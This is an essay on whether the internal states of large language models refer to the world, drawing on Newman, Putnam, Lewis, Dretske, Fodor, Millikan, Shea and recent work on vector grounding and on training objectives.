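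Newton's second law shows the difficulty more simply. If you knew only that one quantity is the product of two others, you could not tell whether the law was about force, which is mass times acceleration, or voltage, which is current times resistance. More laws would narrow the possibilities, but it is not obvious that any number of them would leave only one.

Even the word "and" is not safe. Piantadosi and Hill say that a symbol means "and" only if it combines with the symbols for TRUE and FALSE in the right way. Suppose a network has two states, $a$ and $b$, and an operation that combines them like this:

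$$a * a = a, \qquad a * b = b, \qquad b * a = b, \qquad b * b = b$$

If $a$ is TRUE and $b$ is FALSE, the operation is "and", because it gives TRUE only when both parts are TRUE. But if $a$ is FALSE and $b$ is TRUE, the same operation is "or". Adding an operation that swaps $a$ and $b$ would not help, since it would be "not" either way. We could decide between the two readings by finding that the network asserts the sentences to which it assigns $a$, but then we would rely on what the network does, not only on how its states relate to one another.

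The result about reconstructing a system from measurements of one quantity has a similar limit. Even if the reconstructed geometry is exactly right, you can't tell from it whether the numbers came from a pendulum or a population of foxes.

### Structural correspondence

We can state the idea that structure secures reference more exactly. Let $V$ be a set of vehicles with a relation $R$ among them, and let $W$ be a set of things with a relation $S$ among them. A *structural correspondence* is a one-to-one pairing $f$ of the vehicles with the things such that, for all vehicles $v_1, \dots, v_n$,

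$$R(v_1, \dots, v_n) \quad \text{if and only if} \quad S(f(v_1), \dots, f(v_n)).$$

The two relations can be of different kinds. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, gives the example of place cells in a rat's brain. Cells for adjacent places strongly excite each other, but they need not be adjacent in the brain.

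For example, we can pair the vectors (1, 1), (1, 2) and (4, 6) with Lisbon, Madrid and Warsaw. The relation $R$ holds when one pair of vectors is closer together than another, and $S$ is the same relation among cities. We can also pair the same vectors with the start of the First World War in 1914, its end in 1918 and the end of the Second World War in 1945.

| Pair | Vectors | Cities | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
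| First and second | 1 | about 500 km | 4 years |
| Second and third | 5 | about 2,300 km | 27 years |
| First and third | about 5.8 | about 2,800 km | 31 years |

The order is the same in every column, so the vectors structurally correspond to the cities and equally well to the events. Such a match is easy to arrange with three items, but we would not expect the distances among three hundred cities to match the gaps among three hundred dates by accident. Adding more items helps, however, only if we restrict which relations may count as $S$.

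### Newman's objection

In 1927 Bertrand Russell argued that we know only the structure of the physical world beyond our experience. On his view, we know that some relations with a certain pattern hold among physical things, but not what those relations are. The mathematician M. H. A. Newman replied in 1928 that we would then know almost nothing about that world.

To see why, pair the three vectors with a spoon, the Moon and Napoleon. There seems to be no sense in which the spoon is closer to the Moon than the Moon is to Napoleon, but we can simply define one. Let $S$ hold among these things exactly when $R$ holds among the corresponding vectors:

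$$S = \{(f(v_1), \dots, f(v_n)) : R(v_1, \dots, v_n)\}$$

In mathematics a relation is just a set of ordered lists, so $S$ exists, and the condition for a structural correspondence holds automatically as long as the world contains enough things. If Russell's claim is only that *some* relation gives the world a certain structure, we learn nothing from it except how many things there are.

Structure alone does not favour distance over $S$, even though distance seems to be a genuine relation and $S$ just a list that somebody made up. When a person draws a map, her intentions determine that distances on the paper stand for distances on the ground. No one's intentions do this for the vectors in a network. As Williams points out, if structural correspondence were enough for representation, any structure would be a representation, and its content would be hopelessly indeterminate.

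### Putnam's model-theoretic argument

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates Hilary Putnam's break with metaphysical realism to 1976. That year he gave an argument against it to the American Philosophical Association that resembles Newman's. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen thinks it is clearly right, though he adds that it is not clear what it is right about. It runs roughly as follows:

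1. Imagine a theory of the world that is ideal by our lights. It is consistent, complete and simple, and it predicts every observation correctly, as far as anyone can tell. We leave open whether it is true.
2. Because the theory is consistent, it has a *model*. This is a collection of objects, perhaps numbers, together with an interpretation of the theory's words that makes all its sentences true of those objects.
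3. If the world contains enough things, we can pair the objects in the model with things in the world and carry the interpretation over.
4. So there is an interpretation on which the theory is true of the world.
5. This interpretation meets every condition we could reasonably impose, so nothing makes it the wrong one.
6. So an ideal theory cannot be false.

Realists think an ideal theory could be false, for instance because we might all be brains in vats. They have to reject step 5, which means finding something that makes an interpretation wrong even though it fits everything we say.

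Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, credits Newman with having anticipated the argument. He explains its force with the example of a detective who says, "Jack the Ripper did this, that and the other." The detective's new name refers to whoever did those things. If he decides that a couple committed the murders, he can introduce "Jack the Ripper" and "Jill the Slasher" together. Both introductions work because the other words in his story already refer. Now suppose we tried to introduce every word in the language this way, as referring to whatever makes our whole theory true. Lewis calls this *global descriptivism*. It leads directly to Putnam's conclusion, because almost any world contains things that would make almost any consistent theory true.

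The stronger claim about conceptual roles is hard to distinguish from global descriptivism. If "stamp" gets its reference from its relations to "letter" and "payment", and those words get theirs from their relations to other words, then no word in the system has an independent reference from which the others could get theirs.

### A cat, a mat, a cherry and a tree

Putnam's *permutation argument* starts from an interpretation everyone agrees is correct and produces a rival. For example, a world might contain only a cat named Tom, a mat, a cherry and a tree. Tom is on the mat and scratches it, and the cherry is on the tree. We can swap Tom with the cherry and the mat with the tree, then reinterpret every word to match.

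| Word | Usual interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Tom" | Tom | the cherry |
| "cat" | Tom | the cherry |
| "mat" | the mat | the tree |
| "scratches" | Tom to the mat | the cherry to the tree |
| "is on" | Tom to the mat, the cherry to the tree | the cherry to the tree, Tom to the mat |

"A cat scratches a mat" is true on both interpretations. On the second, it is true because "scratches" now refers to a relation that the cherry has to the tree. "A mat scratches a cat" is false on both. "Everything on a mat is a cat" is true on both. On the second, it is true because the only thing on the tree is the cherry, and "cat" now applies to the cherry.

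This works for every sentence. Call the usual interpretation $I$ and the swap $h$. The permuted interpretation $J$ is

$$J(c) = h(I(c)), \qquad J(P) = \{(h(x_1), \dots, h(x_n)) : (x_1, \dots, x_n) \in I(P)\}$$

for each name $c$ and each predicate $P$. Since $h$ never sends two things to the same thing, a simple sentence such as "Tom is a cat" is true under $J$ if and only if it is true under $I$. The truth of a sentence built with "not", "and" or "or" depends only on the truth of its parts, so these sentences don't change either. If something fits a predicate under $I$, its partner fits it under $J$. Everything is the partner of something, so sentences with "some" and "every" keep their truth values too.

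One might object that this depends on how things happen to be. If Tom got off the mat, "A cat is on a mat" would become false, but the cherry would still be on the tree. Putnam dealt with this by defining "cat\*" and "mat\*" so that what they apply to varies with the circumstances.

| Circumstances | "Cat\*" applies to | "Mat\*" applies to |
|---|---|---|
| A cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree | cherries | trees |
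| A cat is on a mat and no cherry is on a tree | cats | mats |
| No cat is on a mat | cherries | quarks |

In the first two cases a cat\* is on a mat\*, and in the third none is, because no cherry is on a quark. So "A cat\* is on a mat\*" is true in exactly the same circumstances as "A cat is on a mat", even though cats\* are cherries in the actual world and "on" keeps its usual meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one could construct similar reinterpretations for all the predicates of a language.

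This result is stronger than Newman's. Even if something determined the truth condition of every sentence, "cat" could still refer to cats or to cherries. The permutation also preserves the inferences that connect the words. "If it is on a mat, it is a cat" holds for the cherry as it did for Tom, so the role of "cat" among our other words cannot determine whether it refers to cats or to cherries.

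### Just more theory

An obvious answer is causal history. People have used "cat" in their dealings with cats, not cherries. Putnam replied that the causal theory of reference is just more theory. He argued that a realist who (offers) it only adds a sentence to her theory, such as "'Cat' refers to whatever causes people to use it in the right way." The words "refers" and "causes" also need interpreting, and a permuted interpretation can make this sentence true by having "causes" stand for some relation between cherries and speakers.

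Michael Devitt and Lewis think this confuses a constraint with a description of it. Suppose a sign in a park says that all dogs must be on a lead. An owner cannot comply by deciding that "on a lead" means "on the grass". His dog might meet the requirement as he interprets it, but it would still be loose. Similarly, if reference depends on causation, then "cat" refers to whatever stands in the required causal relation to our use of the word. An interpretation may make the sentence "reference depends on causation" true and still violate that constraint.

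Lewis also explains why Putnam can seem to win anyway. Whenever the realist names a constraint on reference, the sceptic asks what makes her words refer, and because she has to reply in words, he can always ask again. But her first answer may have been right, since "truth is one thing, winning disputations is another". Lewis finds a better reason for Putnam's view in the idea that we make our theory of reference true by deciding how to use our words. If we did, every constraint would be something we had said or thought, and therefore more theory. Lewis rejects this idea and concludes that how reference works is not up to us.

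Some of Putnam's defenders read him as challenging realists to explain causation in a way that is both informative and plausible, which he doubted they could do. On this reading, he never required that the words of the causal theory fix their own reference.

Set theory seems to illustrate the difference between meeting a condition and making its description true. Its axioms imply that there is no list of all the real numbers (the numbers we can write as decimals, including infinite ones). Yet if the axioms are consistent, they have a model whose objects we could list as a first, a second, a third and so on. The sentence "There is no list of all the real numbers" is true in this model only because no list of the model's real numbers is one of its objects. A realist will say that the sentence has a different subject when interpreted in this model. But Putnam, and the logician Thoralf Skolem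 long before him, took such models to show that the axioms cannot fix what "set" means.

In 1987 the philosopher Michael Resnik gave an argument that does not depend on this example. Putnam inferred that a model meets every theoretical condition from the fact that it makes every sentence of the theory true. This follows only if the theory can express a condition corresponding to each one the model meets. Resnik's counterexample is a condition Putnam himself relies on, that the model makes all the theory's sentences true. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that a consistent theory that includes elementary arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain a version of "This sentence is not true", which leads to a contradiction. So a model can make every sentence of a theory true without meeting every condition one might place on models.

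According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers seem to think that Lewis and Resnik are right, and their reply works against the permutation argument too. Igor Douven, Barry Taylor and Tim Button have since defended more sophisticated versions of Putnam's argument, and it is an open question whether these succeed. But the reply does not support the view that internal structure is enough to fix reference, because it relies on a relation between words and things outside the system.

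### Natural properties

Lewis himself appealed to the naturalness of certain properties rather than to causation. He thought that a causal theory of reference works no better than a description that mentions causes, such as "the tree that is the source of my word 'beech'", and that such a description really is more theory. He had used naturalness against Kripke's sceptic about "plus", and G. H. Merrill, though not a realist, had suggested it as an answer to Putnam in 1980.

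Naturalness comes in degrees. One could treat the coffee in a cup, a sparrow and a shoe as a single object, but it would be a poor candidate for reference. The best candidates are fundamental physical properties such as mass and charge. Cats rank lower because a definition of "cat" in the language of physics would be very long, and random collections of things rank lower still because their definitions would be far longer. The correct interpretation strikes the best balance between choosing natural referents and making our theory true. An ideal theory could therefore be false, because the interpretations that make it true might all be too unnatural.

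Cats and cherries are about equally natural classes, but exchanging them makes the interpretation as a whole much less natural than ours, because the rest of the vocabulary has to change too. "Animal" would have to apply to dogs and cherries but not to cats, and "scratches" would stand for a relation that nobody could explain without listing cases. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that Lewis meant his constraint to rule out such permutations. He thinks Lewis wanted to show how our total theory could be false, not to settle what individual words refer to. If so, Lewis could leave the permutation argument unanswered, since a permutation never changes a sentence's truth value.

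Putnam found the idea of natural classes "spooky". He later reformulated his argument as an attack on indirect realism, the view that we perceive the world only through our own inner experiences. Reynolds defends this version in *The model theoretic argument, indirect realism, and the causal theory of reference* and suggests that anyone who holds a causal theory of reference should accept that we perceive things directly. By the end of his life Putnam had given up the original conclusion. In *Naturalism, Realism, and Normativity* (2015), he names metaphysical realism as one of three commitments central to his philosophy. His change of mind does not affect the permutation result, because that result is mathematical.

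### When two networks match

Researchers have aligned word vectors from different languages well enough to translate between them, without telling the program in advance which words mean the same. The English vector for "dog" and the French vector for "chien" occupy corresponding positions. Piantadosi and Hill cite this as evidence that such systems capture relations among concepts, and it is good evidence of that. But the alignment only matches one set of vectors with another. If we did not know whether the English vector was about dogs, about cherries or only about the word "dog", we could not find out from the French vector, because we would have the same question about it. Finding that several large models, trained separately, arrange their vectors in the same way would not help either.

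Newman's objection does not make such findings trivial. He could always find a match because he was free to invent the second relation after choosing the objects. Researchers who compare distances among vectors with distances among cities, or with similarities among colours, choose the relation beforehand, and the comparison can easily fail. When it succeeds, they have discovered something about the network, but they still need to find out whether the network uses the match.

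### Exploited correspondences

Williams holds that a structural correspondence can give internal states their content only if the system exploits it. He draws on the philosopher Nicholas Shea and divides this requirement into two conditions.

The first is *causal sensitivity*, which requires that processing inside the system respond to the relation among its vehicles. Suppose the neurons in your brain differ slightly in colour, and their shades happen to match some pattern in your surroundings. The shades would still represent nothing, because no process in the brain responds to them. For a language model, we would therefore have to show that the *relations* between vectors affect processing, not just that individual vectors do.

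Williams finds suggestive evidence of this in a 2024 study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, which found that language models answer the question "What is the capital of Poland?" partly by adding a particular vector to their internal state. The researchers then added this vector where the model would otherwise have named another country. With "China" it led to "Beijing", and with "Somalia" to "Mogadishu". In 37 per cent of cases the intervention had no effect, and in many others it only made the right capital more likely. Williams suggests, speculatively, that the model may compute the difference between "France" and "Paris" and apply it to "Poland". If it does, its processing is sensitive to a relation between vectors.

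The second condition, *success relevance*, is that how well the system does at its task must depend on how closely its internal structure matches the structure in the world. The distances among some patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances among asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responds to the distances among its own patterns, the asteroids do not help explain how it catches flies. Place cells may well meet the condition. According to several models of mammalian route planning, a resting rat uses the connections among its place cells to find the shortest way to a goal, which works only because the connections match the layout of the place.

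Together these conditions exclude Newman's spoon, Moon and Napoleon, since an invented relation among them explains nobody's success. Lewis's distinction also applies here, because the correspondence must really explain the success. Reinterpreting the word "explain" to make that claim true isn't enough. Success usually depends on the system's surroundings, so on Williams's theory the inside of the system no longer fixes content by itself.

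For a text-only model, the most serious alternative to representing the world is representing text. If a model's colour vectors match the similarities among colours, this may be a side effect of their matching the way people use colour words. Williams proposes an experiment to distinguish these possibilities. People probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with its capital, Canberra, so the structure of the text differs in places from the structure of the world. Researchers could adjust a model's vectors to fit one structure more closely, then the other, and see which adjustment improves its performance more. What counts as good performance depends on the model's task, and Williams thinks the model's training determines what that task is.

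### Referential profiles

*Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, a June 2026 paper by the physicist Joo Yull Rhee, combines internal structure with the history of a language. Rhee objects to "referential atomism", which treats reference as a link between one word and one thing. He thinks a speaker who refers to Paris has a *referential profile*, a structured set of abilities to describe the city, distinguish it from others, draw inferences about it and correct mistakes. Different parts of the profile matter when she talks about the Louvre and when she talks about the French government, and she must be able to distinguish both from Paris, Texas.

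This is close to a conceptual role, but Rhee does not claim that a role creates reference. A model can at most inherit the reference that people have already given to "Paris". What he adds to earlier accounts of inheritance is a description of how training turns the patterns in people's writing into numbers. When the next token in the training text is $y$, the error $L$ changes with the score $z_i$ of each token $i$ in the vocabulary by the amount

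$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } i = y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose that after "The Louvre is in" a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6, "London" 0.3 and "Berlin" 0.1, and the text continues with "Paris". The three amounts are then −0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 respectively. Training therefore raises the score of "Paris" and lowers the other two, "London" more than "Berlin". Each example changes a word's score relative to its competitors, so the model can learn to favour "Paris" here and another word after "The capital of Texas is".

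This explains how a model could acquire a rich system of roles, but any text would produce one, even text that nobody had ever used to refer to anything. Rhee's better evidence comes from experiments in which changing an internal state changes the output. In 2024 researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a pattern of activity associated with the Golden Gate Bridge in their model Claude 3 Sonnet. When they amplified it, the model repeatedly mentioned the bridge. Rhee takes the pattern to be an "internal handle" on an entity, which the model has assembled from several tokens.

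The experiment shows that the pattern affects what the model writes. But a pattern that stood only for the phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and the words that usually accompany it could have the same effect. Rhee would answer that the phrase appears where it does in the text because people used it to refer to the bridge. That is a good reason to think the words in the output refer to the bridge. For the pattern itself to refer to the bridge, its relation to the bridge, and not only to the phrase, would also have to improve the model's performance at its task.

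## The view that information and function fix content

When the needle of a fuel gauge points to the halfway mark, the tank is half full, provided that the gauge works. The needle carries information about the fuel, and it would do so even if the driver never looked at it. In 1981 the American philosopher Fred Dretske proposed to explain the content of mental states by relations of this sort. On his definition, a signal $r$ carries the information that something is $F$ if, given the signal, the thing is certain to be $F$, though it was not certain beforehand:

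$$P(F \mid r) = 1$$

A brain state that occurs only when a dog is nearby carries the information that a dog is nearby. According to the simplest informational theory, the state also represents that a dog is nearby. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces current interest in such theories partly to dissatisfaction with the idea that thoughts are like pictures of their objects. A state carries information only if states of its type regularly occur with conditions of a certain type, whereas a single naming can start the chain that connects a name to Feynman.

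### Dogs, and horses in fog

Brain states do not correlate with conditions in the world as closely as this requires. Suppose a farmer has a brain state $D$ that occurs a hundred times in one winter. Ninety-five times he is looking at a dog, and five times at a horse in thick fog. We want to say that $D$ represents dogs and that he made five mistakes. But the probability of a dog given $D$ is only 0.95, so $D$ does not carry the information that a dog is there. It does carry the information that there is a dog or a horse in fog, because the probability of that given $D$ is 1. If $D$ represents what it carries information about, it represents dogs-or-horses-in-fog, and the farmer was right all hundred times.

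The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*, because we can make any mistake count as correct by adding an "or" to what $D$ represents. If a sheep at dusk also sets off $D$, we can add "or sheep at dusk". Settling for a probability of 0.9 would let $D$ carry information about dogs, but "dog or horse in fog" would still have a higher probability than "dog". The pattern of light on the farmer's retina might too. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain the problem to machine-learning researchers with a similar example, and point out that the state could represent any of many links in the chain from the dog to the brain.

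Dretske first suggested that $D$ gets its content while the farmer is learning the concept, when a teacher makes sure that only dogs set $D$ off. Mistakes become possible once the lessons are over. Fodor objected that a horse in fog would also have set $D$ off during the lessons if one had happened to wander past.

Fodor's own solution was *asymmetric dependence*. Horses in fog cause $D$ only because they look like dogs and dogs cause $D$. If dogs stopped causing $D$, horses in fog would stop too. But if the farmer got better glasses and horses in fog no longer caused $D$, dogs still would. The connection with horses depends on the connection with dogs, but not vice versa. On this account, $D$ represents dogs, and it is a mistake when a horse causes it.

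This is an ingenious way to separate errors from correct uses without mentioning the past. It has more trouble explaining why $D$ is about dogs rather than the intermediate links between dogs and $D$. Dogs cause $D$ by way of light on the retina, and if that light stopped causing $D$, the sight of a dog would stop causing it too. Fodor replied that no single pattern of light is essential, since the farmer can also recognise a dog by its bark or its paw prints. This reply is much harder to apply to a text-only model, because dogs affect it only through words, even if there are many of them, such as "dog", "hound" and "chien".

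### The frog and the fly

Frogs snap at flies, and also at small dark pellets thrown past them. Flies set off the snap only because they are small, dark and moving, so on Fodor's account the frog's internal state represents small, dark, moving things. The pellet is also small, dark and moving, so Fodor accepted that the frog makes no mistake when it snaps at it.

Ruth Millikan, another American philosopher, set out a different approach in 1984. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only pumping is their function, because it helps explain why animals with hearts survived to have offspring. A trait can have a function that it fails to perform, as a diseased heart does. Millikan proposed that representations have functions in this sense, and that misrepresentation is a kind of failure. Godfrey-Smith (2006), in *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics*, dates the "teleosemantic"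 programme to this work and David Papineau's in the same decade.

Millikan distinguishes the mechanism that *produces* a signal from the one that *consumes* it. In the frog, certain nerve cells produce the signal, and the tongue and stomach are among its consumers. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when they caught food. The signal therefore represents food, and a frog that swallows a pellet has made a mistake. Papineau's chapter *Teleosemantics* applies the same analysis to monkeys that run up trees when they hear a leopard alarm and look up when they hear an eagle alarm. Each call is true when the listeners' response would be appropriate for their survival.

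Functions can also explain how a signal may be wrong most of the time. Suppose a rabbit bolts at every rustle, and only one rustle in twenty is caused by a fox. The rabbit's alarm state is much better correlated with rustling than with foxes. But natural selection would still keep it, because an unnecessary run uses little energy, while failing to run from a fox can be fatal. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention predator detection as a case in which many false alarms are worth having.

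Philosophers still disagree about what a frog's visual signal represents when the frog snaps at a fly. In an ordinary pond, nearly every small, dark, moving thing is a fly, and nearly every fly is food, so frogs that snapped at any one of the three would have done equally well. Karen Neander held that the signal represents something small, dark and moving, because that is what the frog's visual system evolved to respond to. Coelho Mollo and Millière think it is misguided to worry about exactly which content a state has once we treat these theories as scientific explanations. That may be reasonable for frogs, but the worry is harder to set aside for language models. Text about Poland and the facts about Poland usually go together in training, just as small, dark, moving things and flies do in the pond, and we want to know which of them a model's states are about.

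### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, producing an exact duplicate of a living man. The duplicate greets the man's friends and seems to remember his childhood. If content depends on evolution and learning, the duplicate's thoughts are not about anything, because it has no history of either. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)* (1998), teleological theories are controversial because they make content depend on history.

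Most people find this result hard to believe, because Swampman seems to have a cup of coffee in mind when he reaches for it. Some defenders of the theory answer that he only seems to, just as iron pyrites only seems to be gold. They can also question whether it would be an error if he knocked the cup over. Generations of ancestors and years of practice gave the original man's arm movements the function of getting hold of things, but Swampman has no such history, so his movements don't yet have a function. This reply helps a little, but Swampman would swear at the spilt coffee like anyone else, and he would still seem to have failed to do what he was trying to do.

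The philosopher Nicholas Shea makes the result easier to accept. As Landau and Keren explain, he agrees that Swampman has no settled contents at first, but thinks he will acquire them as he interacts with his surroundings and learns from what happens.

Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a language model in the same position. Engineers fill an untrained network with random numbers that happen to match the parameters of a fully trained model. This Swamp LLM would write the same essays as the trained model, but only its readers' judgments would make some of its answers correct and others incorrect. They add that even brief training would start to give its states functions. In a second version, one network goes through pretraining and feedback, while another goes through pretraining only and happens to arrive at the same parameters. The second would lack any contents that the first got from feedback.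 An ordinary copy of a trained model differs from both the Swamp LLM and this second network, because people made the copy from parameters that training had shaped.

### Outcomes that stabilise behaviour

Evolution is too slow to have given anyone a representation of a traffic light, so a theory of function has to say something about learning. In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Shea starts from outcomes that a system brings about reliably, over a range of starting points and conditions. A rat that can find its way to a feeding box from several corners of a maze, even when someone has blocked the usual route, produces such an outcome. For the outcome to count as the rat's task, it must also help to explain why the rat behaves in this way. Shea recognises three processes that can make this so:

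- *Natural selection.* Ancestors that produced the outcome left more offspring.
- *Persistence.* Producing the outcome has helped this individual to stay alive, so that it is still around to do it.
- *Learning from feedback.* Earlier successes reinforced the behaviour.

The internal states that help the rat reach the box get their content from the information or structure that explains how it gets there. Such a state is wrong if it doesn't match the world in the way the explanation requires. Content can come from a correlation or from a structural correspondence that the system exploits, such as the one between a rat's place cells and the layout of the maze.

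Williams uses Shea's account to describe the frog's task. Small black flying things regularly trigger the frog's tongue. But the behavior persisted because those things were flies, or at least nutritious, so catching something nutritious counts as success. An artificial system can have a task in this sense without eating or reproducing, because learning from feedback is enough.

### What each stage of training rewards

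In pretraining, the feedback comes from a passage of text. If the next token in the passage is $y$ and the network gave it probability $p_y$, the error is

$$L = -\log p_y$$

If a text continues "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw", a network that gave "Warsaw" a probability of 0.9 has an error of about 0.11, and one that gave it 0.1 has an error of about 2.3. The error depends only on the probability the network gave to the word in the text, whether or not that word correctly names Poland's capital. If the writer had mistakenly written "Kraków", training would have rewarded the network for predicting "Kraków". Williams concludes that pretraining stabilises a disposition to produce probable text. Such text is often true, but training does not reward it for being true.

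Feedback training can reward something else, since the people who compare a model's answers may choose the one that is more helpful, or more honest, or less likely to do harm. A recent method, Direct Preference Optimization, adjusts the model from these choices directly, without a second network to predict them. For an answer $a$ that the judges preferred and an answer $b$ that they rejected, the error is

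$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)} - \log\frac{p(b)}{p_0(b)}\right]\right)$$

Here $p_0$ gives the probabilities before this training, $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the training keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. The error falls as the model becomes more likely to give $a$, and less likely to give $b$, than it was at the start.

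Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine judges who choose answers only for their factual accuracy. Training then strengthens the internal states that help the model answer accurately, and accuracy depends on how the world is. They think helpfulness works similarly, since whether advice on unblocking a sink is helpful depends on the sink. Even training on sample instructions and responses might be enough, because carrying out an instruction often requires getting the facts right.

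### Poland moves its capital

Williams separates the two tasks with an example in which Poland officially moves its capital to Kraków. Few people hear about it at first, and most go on writing "Warsaw". A language model that hasn't been retrained also answers "Warsaw". That answer is wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but right if its task is to produce the most likely next word.

| Task | Before the move | While people still write "Warsaw" | Once most people write "Kraków" |
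|---|---|---|---|
| Name Poland's capital | "Warsaw" succeeds | "Warsaw" fails | "Warsaw" fails |
| Produce the likeliest next word | "Warsaw" succeeds | "Warsaw" succeeds | "Warsaw" fails |

The model gives the same answer throughout, so we cannot tell from the answer which task it has. On Williams's view, we have to look at its training. If it has only been pretrained, its answer is a success until people's habits change. If raters also rewarded it for correct answers, it is already making a mistake, like the humans who have not heard the news.

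The task also doesn't settle what the internal states represent. A pretrained model might use a representation of the actual capitals to predict what people will write. If the text so far suggested that the writer was bad at geography, for example, the model could start from the true answer and adjust it to a likely mistake. Another model might go straight from the country's name to the words that usually follow it. After the move, both models' outputs would still be good predictions, but only the first model would have an internal state that was wrong about Poland.

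### The vector grounding problem

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised the problem of grounding for an earlier generation of AI. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese, as a first language, from a dictionary that defined Chinese words only in Chinese. She could look up one string of characters after another forever without learning what any of them meant. Harnad wanted to connect a computer's symbols to its sensory representations. In "The Vector Grounding Problem" (first circulated in April 2023, published in a journal in February 2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this only postpones the question, because something must also connect the sensory representations to the world.

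They reject the other kinds of grounding for similar reasons, which leaves only referential grounding. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a state is referentially grounded if it carries information about something in the world and a history of selection gave it the function of carrying that information. They think a language model can meet the first condition fairly easily, because people who live in the world wrote the text it was trained on. Hardly anybody has come across enriched uranium, but we can think about it because we have heard or read about it from others. A model depends on other people in this way for everything, which Coelho Mollo and Millière admit is a substantial difference.

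For the second condition, they distinguish a model's *proximate* function, which is to predict the next token, from *ultimate* functions that it performs by predicting tokens, such as giving true answers. A heart similarly keeps an animal alive by contracting. Their verdicts on particular systems are as follows:

- A chatbot whose training rewarded factual accuracy has states about the world, at least in the subjects where the training emphasised accuracy.
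- A model that has been through pretraining only may have some in limited domains, such as board games. There are many more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a network can often predict text more economically by keeping track of the situation than by memorising the descriptions.
- CLIP, a system that learns to match pictures with captions, probably has none, because nothing beyond the matching counts as success.
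- A system that adds pictures to an existing language model, as Flamingo and LLaVA do, keeps whatever grounding the language model had.

They also suggest that a model could acquire a new function from a single prompt. If the prompt pairs several colour words with their positions in a colour space and then asks for the position of "cyan", the right answer depends on the colour. The network may in effect infer the task from the examples and organise its activations to suit it. But it gets no feedback during this process and has no chance to correct a wrong answer. This seems very different from the selection that gave hearts their function.

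Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that feedback training is a relatively marginal procedure, and that it would be odd if whether a model's states are about anything depended on it. Pretraining is what makes these systems so impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressiveness is a separate matter, since some very simple animals have states with content. They are right, though the result is surprising. Feedback might leave a particular vector and its effects in the model unchanged, yet the vector would go from being about words to being about Poland. Biological functions can change in a similar way. Feathers probably evolved for warmth or display, and acquired the function of flight when flying began to explain why animals kept them.

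Another reader, Wojciech Kryszak, raised a different difficulty in a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2026 blog post about the paper. He asks how a language model differs from an industrial controller that keeps an oven at the right temperature, whose internal states people also selected because they guide it to success. One could accept that the controller represents the temperature in a very modest way, since content in Coelho Mollo and Millière's sense does not require a mind. But if a language model's states have content only in the sense that an oven controller's do, many people will feel that this is not the kind of content they were asking about.

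### Harding's criteria

A history of selection is difficult to observe in a trained network. In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria that researchers can apply to the network itself. We can illustrate them with the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", where the model has to choose "are" to agree with "keys".

- *Information.* The internal state carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural, so that a probe, a small classifier trained on such states, can tell which it is.
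- *Use.* The model uses this information. If researchers remove it, the model chooses the wrong verb more often.
- *Misrepresentation.* The state can be wrong. If researchers change it to the state that goes with a singular subject, the model writes "is" although the subject is still plural.

The first criterion alone is weak, as the farmer's brain state shows, and the size of modern networks makes it weaker. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues found that larger and better models become more alike in which inputs they treat as similar, and proposed that the models are converging on the structure of reality. Landau and Keren object that two models could match perfectly in this respect and we still might not know whether a given state represents dogs or dogs-or-horses-in-fog. They also cite a 2026 study in which Gröger and colleagues showed that chance matches become more common as networks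 grow. When the researchers corrected for these matches, much of the reported convergence disappeared, though the models still shared some local patterns.

Harding's second and third criteria rule out many accidental correlations. But calling a verb "wrong" presupposes that we know what the model is supposed to do. According to Williams, Harding lets researchers stipulate the task. This causes no problems with grammar, but in the Polish case one researcher could count "Warsaw" as a failure and another could count it as a success for the same network. Williams wants to use the training history to settle which is right.

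The latest attempt at a test, Quigley and Maynard's *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims* (2026), does not close this gap. They ask separately whether a mechanism contributes to success now and whether training retained it because it contributed. They tried this on an agent in a simple grid world and on word vectors. In both cases they found evidence that the mechanism contributes now, but they could not certify that this was why training had retained it.

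The origin of a mechanism's function is easier to investigate in language models than in frogs, whose evolution nobody can rerun in a pond where flies are not food. Engineers can retrain a network with a particular reward left out, or save copies during training to see when a mechanism appears, although this would be extremely expensive for the largest models.

### Absent coconuts and mistaken raters

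Both of Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions are open to doubt. A state that responds to the word "coconut" might carry information about coconuts if the word tended to appear when coconuts were present. But as Williams points out, people constantly write about things that are absent, past, future or imaginary. A word is therefore very poor evidence that the thing it names is nearby. Most people who type "coconut" have no coconut in front of them, and people type "dragon" even though dragons don't exist.

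Information about general facts is more promising. When Kazakhstan moved its capital from Almaty to the city now called Astana in 1997, people soon began finishing the sentence "The capital of Kazakhstan is" differently. Their answer depended on where the capital was, regardless of where they were. Similarly, if coconuts grew underground, text would describe them differently. A model's states can therefore carry information about such facts in the world. This does not explain how a state could be about dragons, since "Dragons breathe fire" is just as regular a pattern in text, even though there are no dragons to produce it.

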